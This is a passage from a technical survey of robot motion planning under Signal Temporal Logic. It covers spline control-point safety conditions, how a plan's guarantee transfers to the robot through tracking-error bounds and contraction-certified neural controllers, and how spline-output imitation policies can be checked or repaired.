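The controller uses the same sets, so the robot doesn't have to follow the plan closely. A quadratic program corrects the input from a tracking controller, using barrier conditions for the current sets and nearby obstacles. If wind pushes the robot off the curve but not out of the current set, the robot is still carrying out the task correctly. The graph method of Chen and colleagues has no such controller, so it would need a bound on the robot's distance from the curve.

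De Carli and colleagues prove that the state stays in the moving set under two conditions, both of which can fail in practice. The controller must satisfy the barrier condition between switches, and the set just before each switch must lie inside the set just after it.

The quadratic program can violate the barrier conditions for the STL tasks, with a large penalty, but it must always satisfy the conditions for obstacles. If the motors cannot satisfy both, the robot avoids the obstacle and may miss its deadline. The proof therefore applies only while the program does not violate the STL conditions.

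The switching condition is harder to meet for robots controlled through force or acceleration. Their barrier conditions also involve velocity, and the required velocity can jump when a new task starts. For example, if the next set shrinks toward a region to the robot's left while the robot is moving right, the robot's position can be inside the set while its velocity violates the new condition. De Carli and colleagues acknowledge that, unless the designer has checked the switching condition with velocities included, the guarantee is then lost until the controller recovers.

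The method was tested on a robot that floats almost without friction on a flat floor, pushed by eight thrusters. The formula allowed four alternative missions, each lasting about two minutes and containing four timed tasks. Planning took 33.9 s, including 18.6 s to build the combined graph and 14.7 s for optimisation. The planner chose a mission that visits two regions, stays in a third from 68 to 75 s, and reaches a fourth between 90 and 116 s. The robot completed it, and its measured value of b never became negative.

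In simulation, a quadrotor with an inaccurate model and random disturbances to its inputs also completed its mission. Planning took 58.4 s. De Carli and colleagues did not compare either result with another planner. The experiments show that the controller can tolerate some tracking error, but each covers only one mission, and they do not establish that the quadratic program would remain feasible from other starting points without slack.

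### Valid plans that the planners miss

None of these methods is complete. Chen and colleagues say that theirs is complete only for trajectories that their automaton accepts, that stay in the chosen regions and that have the prescribed form, and only if the solver doesn't rely on rounding.

The choice of regions excludes some motions. A planner cannot use a gap between obstacles if no region covers it, even if the gap is wide enough for the robot. Engineers can choose regions by hand in the plane, but for a robot arm they need an algorithm that grows regions around chosen configurations. These regions may cover only a small part of the free space.

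The form of the curve is also restrictive, because each vertex contributes one piece of fixed degree and a path cannot visit the same vertex twice. Suppose a robot's only task is to be at a charger at least once every 10 s, and a single region covers the charger. Regular visits would satisfy the formula, but the robot cannot return after leaving because this would repeat a vertex, so the planner can only make it stay. Adding copies of the vertex would allow more visits but make the graph larger.

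The planner's condition for smooth joins between pieces is also stricter than the motion requires. The planner matches the position and time curves separately, so each piece must begin with the same position step and the same time step that ended the previous piece. A piece that ends with a step of 1 m in 1 s therefore can't be followed by one that begins with a step of 2 m in 2 s, even though the velocities are equal. Matching only the ratio of position step to time step would keep the velocity continuous, but that condition isn't convex.

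The convex hull condition is also still conservative. Splitting the curve made it less so in the drone example, but a graph planner would need extra vertices or more control points per vertex to gain the same freedom. The moving sets of De Carli and colleagues also exclude some trajectories that satisfy the formula. In the example, a robot that waits 5 s at the start and then drives fast enough to meet the deadline satisfies the formula but leaves the shrinking set.

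Rounding can fail even when the graph contains a valid path. Suppose two routes lead to the same region, one arriving after 2 s and the other after 6 s, and the robot must leave the region by 4 s. The relaxation can give each route a weight of one half and use the average arrival time of 4 s. If rounding picks the slow route, no valid curve exists. Trying more paths makes failure less likely, and De Carli and colleagues try up to 12 in their quadrotor simulation. Solving the mixed-integer problem exactly avoids the failure but can take far longer.

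Bahari Kordabad and colleagues propose another way to handle the choices. They expand the formula into sets of conditions, each of which is enough to satisfy it. For instance, if time starts at 0, "at both of the first two steps, A holds within the next two steps" reduces to three alternatives: A holds at step 1, at step 2, or at both 0 and 3. The planner ranks the alternatives using a rough solution based on smooth robustness, then tries them in order, solving an ordinary nonlinear problem for each.

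A poor ranking slows the search but doesn't remove any alternatives, so the method is complete as long as the nonlinear solver finds a solution whenever one exists. The method constrains only sampled states, so the trajectory could violate the formula between samples. The same search could use pieces of a curve, replacing "the state at step k satisfies the predicate" with "all control points of piece k satisfy the predicate". Any plan it found would then satisfy the formula at every instant, though the hull test could still reject valid curves.

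## From the planned curve to the moving system

Conditions on control points can prove that a planned curve satisfies an STL formula at every instant, but a robot never follows the curve exactly. It may start slightly off the plan, its motors respond late, and wind pushes it sideways. Extending the guarantee to the robot's motion requires a bound on the tracking error and a plan robust enough to satisfy the formula despite any error within that bound. The guarantee then covers the closed-loop system for the starting states and disturbances under which the bound holds.

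### How much robustness the plan needs

If the tracking error never exceeds e while the formula applies, and every predicate function g has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, then at each instant the value of g for the robot is within Le of its value for the plan.

The rest of the formula cannot enlarge this difference. Negation only changes signs. If every number in a list changes by at most Le, the smallest and the largest also change by at most Le, and all the other STL operators take minima and maxima. Working outwards from the predicates gives

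ρ(robot) ≥ ρ(plan) − Le

If a plan's continuous-time robustness is above Le, the robot is therefore guaranteed to satisfy the formula. With signed distances, L = 1 and this is the tube of Fainekos and Pappas.

The four-piece plan passes 0.5 m from the rectangular obstacle and ends 1 m inside the goal, so its robustness is 0.5 m. If the tracking error is at most 0.3 m, the robot stays at least 0.2 m from the obstacle and gets at least 0.7 m inside the goal. If the error can reach 0.6 m, this argument no longer guarantees that the robot avoids the obstacle.

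The choice of predicate function affects how much clearance the plan needs. Some planners write obstacle avoidance as |x − o|² − r² ≥ 0 to keep it polynomial. In a workspace that extends 5 m from the obstacle's centre, this function has L = 10, so a tracking error of 0.1 m requires a robustness above 1. For an obstacle of radius 0.3 m, that means a clearance of 0.74 m, although 0.1 m would be enough.

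Tracking error also compares the planned and actual positions at the same instant. The plan passes the obstacle at 1.2 m/s, so a robot that follows the path perfectly but half a second late has an error of 0.6 m there. The robot would still avoid the obstacle and meet the deadline, but this argument cannot prove it.

### Curves a quadcopter can follow

Like the bicycle model of a car, a quadcopter is differentially flat. Its position and yaw angle, with their derivatives, determine the whole state and input. Freire and Xu (2021), in *Flatness-based Quadcopter Trajectory Planning and Tracking with Continuous-time Safety Guarantees*, use this to plan with B-splines. The rotors push only along the drone's own vertical axis, so the thrust per unit mass has to be

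T = √(ẍ² + ÿ² + (z̈ + g)²)

where g is now the acceleration due to gravity, and the drone must tilt until its axis points along the vector (ẍ, ÿ, z̈ + g). Hovering takes 9.81 m/s². Accelerating forwards at 3 m/s² takes 10.26 m/s² and a tilt of 17°. The third derivative of position determines how fast the drone must rotate.

A quadcopter that starts exactly on a sufficiently smooth curve can therefore stay on it, as long as nothing disturbs the quadcopter and its motors can supply the inputs. The four-piece plan is not smooth enough, because its acceleration jumps from 0.96 m/s² to zero at 2.5 s, and the drone's tilt would have to change by 5.6° instantly.

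Flatness also turns limits on the motors into limits on the curve. A maximum thrust keeps the acceleration inside a ball, and a maximum tilt keeps it inside a cone. Both sets are convex, so if the control points of the acceleration lie in both, the limits hold at every instant. To limit the rotation rate to ω, Freire and Xu keep the thrust above some value ζ and the third derivative of position below ωζ.

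### A tube of fixed width

The same study adds a controller that keeps the drone within δ of the plan on each axis. Let E be the error on one axis. The barrier functions δ − E and δ + E, treated in two stages like the distance to the wall earlier, limit the acceleration of the error to

−a₁Ė − a₂(E + δ) ≤ Ë ≤ −a₁Ė − a₂(E − δ)

where a₁ and a₂ are positive constants. The upper limit exceeds the lower one by 2a₂δ, so an allowed acceleration always exists. A quadratic program picks the one closest to what an ordinary tracking controller requests. The drone then stays in the tube if it starts there with a small enough velocity error.

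Freire and Xu use δ = 0.1 m and a₂ = 8 per second squared. The straight-line error can reach √3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.17 m, so an STL plan would need a robustness above 0.17 m. If each predicate limits only one coordinate, a robustness above 0.1 m is enough.

The corrections use up thrust. They can change the planned acceleration by up to 4a₂δ = 3.2 m/s² on each axis, or 5.5 m/s² in total. If the motors can produce twice the force of gravity, the plan may use only 14.1 of the available 19.6 m/s², of which hovering takes 9.8.

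The proof assumes that the drone produces any commanded acceleration immediately, that the controller updates continuously, and that there are no disturbances. The last assumption is easy to relax. An unmodelled acceleration of up to w widens the tube by w/a₂ on each side, so a disturbance of 0.8 m/s² would double δ to 0.2 m, if the motors have enough thrust to respond.

Freire and Xu tested the method on a real Crazyflie 2.1, a palm-sized quadcopter, and solved the quadratic program 100 times a second. One plan is a gentle 30 s flight that passes within 5 cm of eight waypoints and never tilts the drone more than 1.75°. The requirements were limits on the state and input and included no temporal logic formula.

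### An error bound that depends on the plan

A robot usually tracks a slow, smooth motion better than an aggressive one, so a single worst-case bound on tracking error is larger than necessary for the easy parts of a plan. In *Bézier Reachable Polytopes*, Csomay-Shanklin and Ames (2024) let the bound depend on the planned input. They plan with a simple model, such as the robot's centre of mass, while a tracking controller runs the full robot. A tracking certificate gives the largest possible error for each planned input.

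Suppose the tracking error is at most 0.05 + 0.02|u| metres, where u is the planned acceleration in m/s². Near a wall, the plan needs a margin of 0.15 m while accelerating at 5 m/s², but only 0.05 m while coasting. The study bounds the tracking controller's output in a similar way to keep it within the motors' limits. It then replaces these conditions with stricter linear inequalities on the control points. The convex hull property guarantees that the conditions hold at every instant of the curve, and the certificate extends this guarantee to the robot's actual motion.

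For curves of the lowest suitable degree, the start and end states determine all the control points through linear equations. The end states that the robot can safely reach from a given start in a fixed time therefore form a polytope. A higher-level planner can sample many states and link two of them when the polytope of states reachable from one overlaps the polytope of states that can reach the other. It can then search the graph for a route.

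The printed margin is too small for slanted constraints because it multiplies the largest component of the error by the Euclidean length of the constraint vector. For x + y ≤ d, an error of 0.1 m on both axes changes the left side by 0.2 m, but the printed formula gives a margin of only 0.14 m. Replacing the Euclidean length with the sum of the vector's absolute values restores the guarantee.

In simulation, the method swung up a pendulum with torque limits from 5 down to 0.5 Nm, and tighter limits needed longer sequences of curves. On hardware, the hopping robot ARCHER had to cross a room. It failed when the planner was given the far side directly as its target, and succeeded when the graph search supplied intermediate waypoints. Csomay-Shanklin and Ames give no numerical error bound or disturbance model for ARCHER, so the crossing is evidence that the planner is useful but does not test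 the guarantee.

Their constraints apply throughout the motion and do not include deadlines or alternatives. Since the final conditions are linear in the control points, an STL planner could probably impose them piece by piece along with its own constraints.

### A bound that shrinks during the flight

Yuan and Liu (2025), in *Continuous-Time Control Synthesis for Multiple Quadrotors under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, apply the transfer argument to full STL plans. Their model includes the drone's rotation, which Freire and Xu left to a fast inner controller. The direction of a drone's thrust depends on its orientation, so an orientation error can make the position error grow before the controller reduces it. Yuan and Liu bound the orientation error by a decaying exponential and use this to bound the position error, which peaks and then decays.

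An optimiser chooses the controller's gains to minimise the peak. The result is 0.61 m in position and 1.46 m/s in velocity, compared with 0.80 m and 1.90 m/s for an earlier controller with the same gain on every axis. The peak also depends on how large an initial error the analysis allows. Yuan and Liu drew 5,000 random starts, within 0.2 m and 0.2 m/s of the plan on each axis and with small errors in orientation and rotation rate, and counted how many met the assumptions:

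| Allowed initial position and velocity error (value of a combined measure) | Peak position error | Peak velocity error | Starts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.52 m | 1.36 m/s | 15.8% |
| 0.4 (used in the tests) | 0.61 m | 1.46 m/s | 31.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 m | 1.54 m/s | 52.3% |

So the guarantee in the tests excludes about two thirds of these starts, even though none is far from the plan.

The planner uses the Bézier encoding of Yuan and colleagues, which gives each piece its own robustness. Each piece needs at least the current error bound plus 0.2 m for the drone's size. That is 0.81 m at first and approaches 0.2 m later, so the drone can use narrow gaps once its error has died down. The plans in the three main tests have a lowest robustness of 0.3 m, and a planner with a constant 0.61 m bound would have rejected them. (The encoding's error in its time windows has no effect here,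 because the "eventually" and "until" windows run to the end of the plan.)

The tests were simulations of a narrowing corridor, a task with crossing routes and a 2 s stay, and a puzzle in which one drone must fetch a key before either can pass a door. Planning took 0.07 s for the corridor, 11.92 s for the crossing routes and 1.28 s for the puzzle. In 100 tracking trials per drone, the position error fell below 1 cm after about 1.6 s on average, while the earlier controller took about 4.4 s.

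The model has no disturbances, so the error bound can decay to zero. In steady wind, the bound would level off at a positive value, which the planner would have to add everywhere. The analysis also assumes that the motors can supply whatever thrust and torque the controller computes.

Collision avoidance between drones has a weaker guarantee than the STL formula. The planner keeps the planned curves at least 0.2 m apart but adds no margin for tracking error. Near the peak of the error bound, each drone can be 0.61 m off its curve, so guaranteeing 0.2 m between two drones would require planned curves 1.42 m apart. Yuan and Liu report actual distances of at least 0.46 m, but they checked only every 0.2 s, and two drones flying toward each other, each at the permitted 3 m/s, close 1.2 m in that time. Adding twice the current error bound to the required separation between curves would extend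 the guarantee to the drones' actual positions.

### A neural network as the tracking controller

The transfer argument needs only the bound e, so the tracking controller can be a neural network if someone can prove such a bound for it. One way to do this is to compute a reachable tube around the plan, but each new plan needs a new tube. A single contraction proof can cover many plans.

A system is contracting if any two of its trajectories converge at a known rate. For example, the difference between two trajectories of ẋ = −0.5x + r(t) under the same input r shrinks in proportion to e^(−0.5t), whatever r is. If the closed-loop system is contracting and the planned motion is one of its trajectories, the robot's motion converges to the planned motion.

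Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train a network π for this purpose. Given a planned state x′(t) and planned input u′(t), the controller applies

u = π(x) − π(x′(t)) + u′(t)

On the plan, the two network outputs cancel and the controller applies u′, so the plan is a trajectory of the closed loop.

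To prove that neighbouring trajectories converge, they train a second network that defines a way to measure distance. It outputs a matrix Θ(x), and the squared length of a small displacement v at x is vᵀMv, with M = ΘᵀΘ + aI. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the closed-loop dynamics and Ṁ is the rate of change of M along the motion, lengths shrink at rate c or faster when

MJ + JᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM

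has no positive eigenvalue. This must hold at every state in a region, so testing sample states is not enough. The check takes three steps:

1. Write the matrix above as G + Gᵀ, and use CROWN to bound every entry of G over a whole set of states.
2. Find the largest eigenvalue of A + Aᵀ over all matrices A whose entries lie within those bounds.
3. Add any positive result to the training loss, so that training pushes it down to zero.

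For any vector v, the worst matrix in step 2 depends only on the signs of v's components, so for ten states it is enough to test 2¹⁰ = 1,024 matrices. Testing every combination of upper and lower bounds would mean testing more than 10³⁰.

Bounding G instead of the full sum also makes the bounds tighter, because fewer terms repeat the same variable. In a one-dimensional example in the paper, using G narrows the bounds from [−5.75, 1.5] to [−5, 0], and only the narrower bounds prove contraction.

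The only system tested is a simulated quadrotor with ten states. Each network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The certified region covers positions within 10 m of the origin on each axis, velocities up to 5 m/s on each axis, and roll and pitch up to 22.5°. The certified contraction rate is 0.1 per second. Training took 644 s on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

### Passing the STL guarantee to the neural controller

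Harapanahalli and colleagues do not consider STL, but their theorem and the transfer argument fit together. What follows is an inference from the two results. The trained distance measure lies between 1 and √50 times ordinary distance, so the tracking error satisfies

|x(t) − x′(t)| ≤ √50 · e^(−0.1t) · |x(0) − x′(0)|

The bound starts at about seven times the initial error and takes almost 20 s to fall to the initial error. The error combines all ten states, which are measured in metres, m/s, m/s² and radians.

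Suppose a smoother version of the four-piece plan keeps its 0.5 m robustness and never tilts the drone by more than 0.1 radians. The proof holds only while every state within the error bound of the plan lies in the certified region, which ends at a tilt of 0.39 radians. The error bound must therefore stay below 0.29, so the initial error can be at most 0.04. The position error then stays below 0.29 m, which is less than the 0.5 m robustness, so the drone satisfies the formula at every instant.

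The plan must also satisfy the model's equations exactly, which flatness ensures. The inputs must enter the dynamics in a way that is compatible with the distance measure. For this quadrotor, they do if the measure does not depend on thrust or the three angles, which the inputs change directly.

The motors must also be able to supply the planned input plus the network's correction, but the theorem does not account for input limits, which Harapanahalli and colleagues leave to future work. They also do not establish that the drone stays in the certified region from every start inside it. In their simulations, the drone left the region from some of the randomly chosen starts. The controller brought it back, but the proof does not cover these runs.

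Disturbances are a more serious obstacle. By a standard extension of the contraction argument, an unmodelled acceleration of up to w adds at most √50 · w/0.1 ≈ 71w to the error bound. Even for a drone that starts exactly on the plan, the guarantee would then cover disturbances of only up to about 0.004 m/s², far less than a light wind can produce. The real error may be much smaller than the bound, but a useful guarantee outdoors would need a faster certified contraction rate or a distance measure closer to ordinary distance. Holding the input constant between updates has a similar effect, because the difference between the held input and the one the controller would currently give acts as another disturbance.

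## Neural policies that output splines

A guarantee on a robot's motion needs a plan that satisfies the formula. The methods so far get that plan from an optimiser, but a neural policy could supply it instead. In 2026, several groups published spline policies, which predict the control points of a curve rather than a list of sampled actions, as earlier policies did. The convex hull property bounds each predicted curve at every instant, but it doesn't make the network predict safe control points. The proofs for these policies cover the shape of each planned curve, while the evidence on collisions and completed tasks comes only from tests.

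### From demonstrations to control points

All five policies learn by imitating demonstrations, which are recorded motions of a robot controlled by a person or an expert planner. The usual baseline is Diffusion Policy, which uses a diffusion model to generate a short sequence of actions, executes part of it and then generates the next.

Yang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *ABPolicy*, record a robot arm's joint angles and gripper opening 30 times a second. They cut the recordings into windows of 40 actions and fit a cubic B-spline s(t) to each joint separately, choosing the control points that minimise

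Σ (aₜ − s(t))²

where aₜ is the recorded action at step t. With eight control points per window, the average error was less than a third of that of the next best encoding they tested. A network then learns to produce these control points from camera images and the robot's recent states. It uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion that turns random noise into data in a few steps.

In *SanD-Planner*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to a four-legged robot that must reach a goal without a map. Their diffusion model takes four depth images, the goal's relative position and the heading of the previous plan. It outputs eight control points for a path of about 6 m. The training data came from 500 simulated journeys by an expert planner.

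*Spline Policy* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps existing policy networks and changes only their output, replacing 16 actions with eight spline parameters. It mainly uses quadratic Bézier pieces. *LieSpline-DP* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts control poses, each of which combines the gripper's position and orientation.

In *B-spline Policy*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) let the network predict the knots as well. Their fitting procedure adds knots where the curve is furthest from the demonstration until the largest error is below a tolerance or the number of knots reaches a limit. Slow, precise phases such as grasping therefore get more control points than a simple reach.

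Fitting splines to demonstrations already introduces a small risk, because a demonstration that barely clears an obstacle can become a training curve that hits it. Least squares minimizes the total squared error but can leave larger errors at single instants, and the tolerance Han and colleagues use applies only at the recorded instants.

### Joining one curve to the next

The robot follows only part of each curve before the next one arrives. In several of these systems it also keeps moving while the network computes, which takes about 90 ms in ABPolicy, so the new curve may not start where the robot now is. The policies handle this in different ways:

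| Policy | How a new curve joins the old one | What the join preserves |
|---|---|---|
| SanD-Planner | Starts at the robot's position, with the previous heading as a network input | Heading, approximately |
| ABPolicy | Refits the first few control points to the actions already executed | Position, velocity and acceleration, approximately |
| Spline Policy | Imposes linear equations on the control points next to the join | Position, and velocity if required |
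| B-spline Policy | Starts from the point on the new curve closest to the last action | Position, approximately |
| LieSpline-DP | Reuses three control poses from the old curve | Position, velocity and acceleration |

If two cubic B-splines with evenly spaced knots share the three control points that determine the curve at a knot, their position, velocity and acceleration match there, whatever the network predicts next. The position at the knot is one sixth of the first control point plus four sixths of the second and one sixth of the third. The weight of the fourth control point grows with the cube of the time since the knot, so that point does not affect position, velocity or acceleration at the knot.

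Yang and colleagues' least-squares refitting makes the mismatch at the joins small but does not guarantee continuity, although they say it does. In their test, the average jitter at the joins fell from 0.0170 to 0.0097.

Refitting also changes control points after the network predicts them, so a safety check must run on the final curve, including any control points carried over from the previous curve.

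### Success rates

| Policy | Test | Spline policy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SanD-Planner | Simulated obstacle courses, 2,020 runs | 90.1% | 89.8% |
| SanD-Planner | Simulated indoor scenes, 4,040 runs | 72.0% | 65.7% |
| ABPolicy | Three real tasks with moving objects, 20 runs each | 67% on average | 50% |
| ABPolicy | Four real tasks with fixed objects, 20 runs each | 81% on average | 59% |
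| Spline Policy | Pushing a block to a target in simulation, best score | 0.95 (diffusion), 0.96 (flow matching) | 0.98, 0.97 |
| B-spline Policy | Clearing a real table | 18 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| B-spline Policy | Stacking real cups with two arms | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| LieSpline-DP | Pouring water with a real arm | 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| LieSpline-DP | Hooking a real bucket on a rope | 20 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
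| LieSpline-DP | Stacking three real cubes | 16 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

SanD-Planner's baseline is NavDP, a diffusion planner trained on 200,000 trajectories. The baseline for ABPolicy and LieSpline-DP is Diffusion Policy, and for the other two it is the same kind of network that outputs sampled actions.

Smooth motion seems to explain much of the gain in pouring and hooking, where jerky commands made the water slosh and the rope swing. Xie and colleagues found no such advantage in simulation, where their policy's best success rates on the two most precise tasks were 97.3% and 93.3%, compared with 99.3% and 97.3% for the baseline.

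Some of the other gains have causes besides the spline. When ABPolicy stopped to wait for the network, it averaged 48% on moving objects, slightly below the baseline, so the improvement there came from computing during the motion. In an ablation by Wang and colleagues, B-splines reached 93.0% on obstacle courses and waypoints reached 75.5%, but the eight waypoints covered only 1.4 m, compared with 6 m for the B-splines. An ordinary interpolating spline, which is a fairer comparison because it covered the same distance as the B-spline, reached 75.0%. An interpolating spline passes through all its points, so an error in a distant one disturbs the whole path, whereas each control point of a B-spline affects only a few neighbouring pieces.

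None of these results is a proof. Even the perfect records cover only 20 runs each, from starts like those in the test.

### What the hull property covers

Tian and colleagues suggest using the hull property for joint limits and safe corridors, but in their own work they mainly constrain the ends and joins of curves. Wang and colleagues use it to bound the effect of prediction errors. If every predicted control point is within ε of the correct one, the whole path is within ε of the correct path.

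Both uses start from control points that are already good. If the network puts the two ends of a curve on opposite sides of a wall that spans the room, the curve must cross the wall, and decoding the spline does not prevent this. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that an inappropriate spline can still make the task fail.

The guarantee also depends on what the control points represent. ABPolicy predicts joint angles, so a hull test can prove that the arm respects its joint limits. The gripper's position depends on those angles through sines and cosines, so proving that it avoids an obstacle requires convex regions of safe joint angles, which are harder to find.

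LieSpline-DP's decoder combines rotations and translations instead of averaging positions, so the hull property does not apply to positions. Suppose the first two control poses coincide, the last two coincide 1 m away, and the gripper turns by 90° in the plane of motion. The hull of the four positions is a straight line 1 m long, but the decoded path is a circular arc whose midpoint is 0.21 m from that line. A safety test would need to allow for this deviation or use separate splines for position and orientation.

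### Checking each curve and keeping a fallback

One way to close the gap is to test each predicted curve before the robot follows it. The conditions on control points are the same whether an optimiser or a network produced them. The four-piece plan around the rectangular obstacle needed only 32 comparisons, so testing 16 such candidates would take about 500, far less computation than running the network. An accepted curve satisfies the formula at every instant, given the obstacles on the robot's map. This holds for any network, including one that reads images, because the check does not depend on the network's internals.

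SanD-Planner has part of this design. At each update, it generates 16 candidate paths, builds a distance map from the latest depth image and scores each path at evenly spaced waypoints. The score combines clearance, path length and distance to the goal. Because the planner checks only the waypoints, it would need a clearance margin of half the waypoint spacing to cover the path between them. A bigger weakness is that it always takes the best-scoring candidate, even if all 16 hit something.

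A sound design needs a fallback that is always available, and the previous plan can serve as one. The robot accepts a new plan only if the motion so far, followed by the new plan, satisfies the original formula. Otherwise it continues with the old plan. If the first plan passes, then at every later moment the motion so far, followed by the rest of the current plan, satisfies the formula.

Testing the whole motion matters because replanning can cause a robot to miss an "eventually" deadline even when every plan is valid on its own. For example, a robot 8 m from a charger can drive at 2 m/s and must come within 0.5 m of the charger within 10 s. If the policy proposes every second to wait 5 s and then drive for 3.75 s, each plan would get the robot there within 10 s of the plan's own start. But the robot executes only the first second of each plan, so it never starts driving.

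With the original deadline, the check accepts the plan made at 0 s, which arrives at 8.75 s, and the plan made at 1 s, which arrives at 9.75 s. It rejects the plan made at 2 s because it would arrive at 10.75 s. The robot keeps following the plan from 1 s and reaches the charger in time.

Successive plans can also conflict in space. Wang and colleagues found that when a robot was near a symmetrical obstacle such as a pillar, its plans alternated between passing on the left and on the right until the robot collided. Giving the network the previous heading raised the success rate from 86% to 93%. The added input makes consistent plans more likely, whereas the rule above would always leave the robot with one complete plan around the pillar.

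The rule assumes that each plan covers the rest of the formula's time span, but these policies rarely plan that far ahead. ABPolicy plans about 1.1 s ahead. For longer deadlines, each plan could be checked against the moving sets of De Carli and colleagues. In the corridor, the set contains distances x up to 8.5 − 0.8t, and a simple controller that drives at 0.8 m/s can keep the robot in the set until it reaches the charger. If a cubic piece covers the time from 4 to 5 s, its four control values must be at most 5.3, 5.03, 4.77 and 4.5 m. A piece that meets these limits leaves the robot in a state from which the simple controller can still meet the deadline. If a piece fails, that controller takes over.

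A fallback can also become invalid, for example when a person steps into its path. The robot can then brake but may miss its deadline. Meng and Fan's backup policy for STL tasks already checks predicted trajectories and replaces those that fail, but it works on sampled states and has no fallback that is guaranteed to be safe. None of the five spline policies checks a temporal formula.

### Projecting control points onto an allowed set

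Instead of rejecting a bad curve, a policy could repair it by finding the closest control points that pass the test:

minimise Σ |γ′ₖ − γₖ|², subject to every γ′ₖ lying in the convex set for its piece

Here γₖ are the predicted control points and γ′ₖ are the repaired ones. The problem can also include equations for smooth joins and limits on speed, and it stays convex once the planner has assigned pieces to regions and times.

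Suppose the piece that passes above the rectangular obstacle must stay at y ≥ 1 m, and the network predicts heights of 1.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.5 m. The midpoint of the curve is at 0.825 m, inside the obstacle. Projection raises both inner values to 1 m, which puts the midpoint at 1.125 m, although raising them to 0.833 m would have been enough. The projection also changes the velocity at both ends of the piece, so it must adjust the neighbouring pieces to keep the joins smooth.

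For a temporal formula, the planner of Chen and colleagues can supply the allowed set. Their soundness theorem covers every feasible solution, not just the optimal one, so once the route through their graph is fixed, projecting the network's output onto the remaining constraints would give the same guarantee. This requires solving one convex problem per update, and the robot still needs a fallback in case the problem has no solution. A repaired curve may satisfy the formula but miss the object it was meant to grasp.

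When the allowed set is known in advance, the network's last layer can enforce it without solving a problem. For a set with corners v₁, …, vₘ, the network outputs m numbers zⱼ for each control point and the layer computes

γₖ = Σ e^(zⱼ) vⱼ / Σ e^(zⱼ)

The output layer computes each control point as a weighted average of a convex set's corners, with positive weights, so the point is always inside the set. The curve then stays in the set for every possible input, including every camera image, so the guarantee covers all of the policy's plans. This works well for joint limits or a fixed workspace. Obstacles are harder because the layer fixes in advance which side the robot passes on.

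Work on spline policies has taken only small steps in this direction. Han and colleagues repair knots that the network predicts out of order by raising each one to just above its predecessor, which makes the spline valid but does not make it safe.

Another planner combines diffusion, Bézier curves and barrier functions, but it penalises violations instead of excluding them. Liu, Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Safe Planning for Black-Box Systems via MAP Inference with Truncated Diffusion Priors*, assume that the system's equations are unknown and that only a simulator is available. Their method has three steps:

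1. Start generating a sequence of control inputs with a diffusion model, and stop once the model has settled on one type of behaviour.
2. Approximate the remaining possibilities by a normal distribution over Bézier control points B, with mean μ and covariance Σ.
3. Search for the control points that minimise τJ(B) + ½(B − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(B − μ), where τ is a positive weight and J adds up penalties for barrier violations, control effort and distance from the goal.

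The search evaluates J by simulation and needs no derivatives. But the Bézier curve describes the inputs, not the path, so its convex hull doesn't guarantee that the robot avoids obstacles. If the control values of an acceleration curve all lie between −1 and 1 m/s², so does the acceleration, but a robot that starts at rest could still be 50 m away after 10 s.

The barrier condition also compares only consecutive time steps. It requires h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ)h(xₖ), where h is positive in the safe set and γ is a constant of at most 1. In the running example, h is the clearance, and its values at the three samples are 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2 m. With γ = 0.9, the second and third values must be at least 0.12 and 0.02 m, so the path through the obstacle's centre meets the condition.

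Liu and colleagues derive a sufficient condition under which their approximate solution preserves barrier safety, but the barrier condition applies only at the time steps, not between them. The penalty for violating it has a large weight, but the search can still accept a small violation if that reduces the other terms enough. The task is to reach a goal safely, and it is not specified by a temporal logic formula.

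### Bounding the outputs over a set of inputs

Checking and projection act on one curve at a time. Bound propagation methods such as CROWN can bound each control value over a whole set of inputs. Applying the hull test to the worst values within those bounds can then prove in advance that the policy produces only safe curves for those inputs.

The drone example shows how much uncertainty the test can absorb. Its control values were 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 m, the height limit was 0.3 m, and the curve passed only after a split into two halves. Suppose the network's output can differ from each of these values by up to 0.05 m. Every new control value after the split is an average of old ones, so it also changes by at most 0.05 m:

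| Part of the curve | Control values | Lowest possible values |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.5, 0.35, 0.425, 0.5 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.375, 0.45 |
| Second half | 0.5, 0.575, 0.65, 0.5 | 0.45, 0.525, 0.60, 0.45 |

The lowest value is exactly at the limit, so the test still passes. Splitting the curve into quarters raises the lowest nominal value to 0.406 m, which allows errors of up to about 0.106 m. More splits cannot raise that allowance above about 0.113 m, because the curve itself comes that close to the limit.

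Speed is more sensitive because it depends on differences between control values. If one value rises by 0.05 m and its neighbour falls by the same amount, the velocity control value changes by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 m/s. The drone's speed bound then rises from 0.9 to 1.2 m/s, above the 1 m/s limit. Splitting doesn't help, because the drone could actually start its descent at 1.2 m/s.

If the bounds are tight enough, this method proves that every plan the policy makes for inputs in the set satisfies the formula. Like reachable tubes, it has difficulty with "eventually" because plans for different inputs can reach the target at different times. Splitting the input set can help.

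Obstacles that the robot can pass on either side cause a more basic problem. Suppose a pillar stands between the robot's possible starts and its goal, and a policy that takes positions as input passes it on the left from some starts and on the right from others. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so as the start moves from one group to the other, the planned path shifts continuously from left to right, and in the plane it must cross the pillar on the way. Some start in between therefore produces a collision, so a sound method can't certify the whole set. Selecting among several candidate paths avoids this, because the selected path can jump from one side to the other.

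Diffusion and flow-matching policies also take random noise as input. Different noise samples can send the robot left or right of the same pillar, so bounds that contain the trajectories for every sample also contain the pillar. Fixing the noise removes this variation, but the verifier must still propagate bounds through the network at every denoising step (ten in ABPolicy), and the bounds loosen at each step.

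Image inputs make the input set hard to define, as with the taxiing aircraft, and require much larger networks. ABPolicy, for example, processes images with DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network. None of the five papers bounds control points over a set of inputs, either for a temporal formula or for simple obstacle avoidance. A first attempt to do so would probably need a small network that takes positions and velocities as input and produces its output in one pass.

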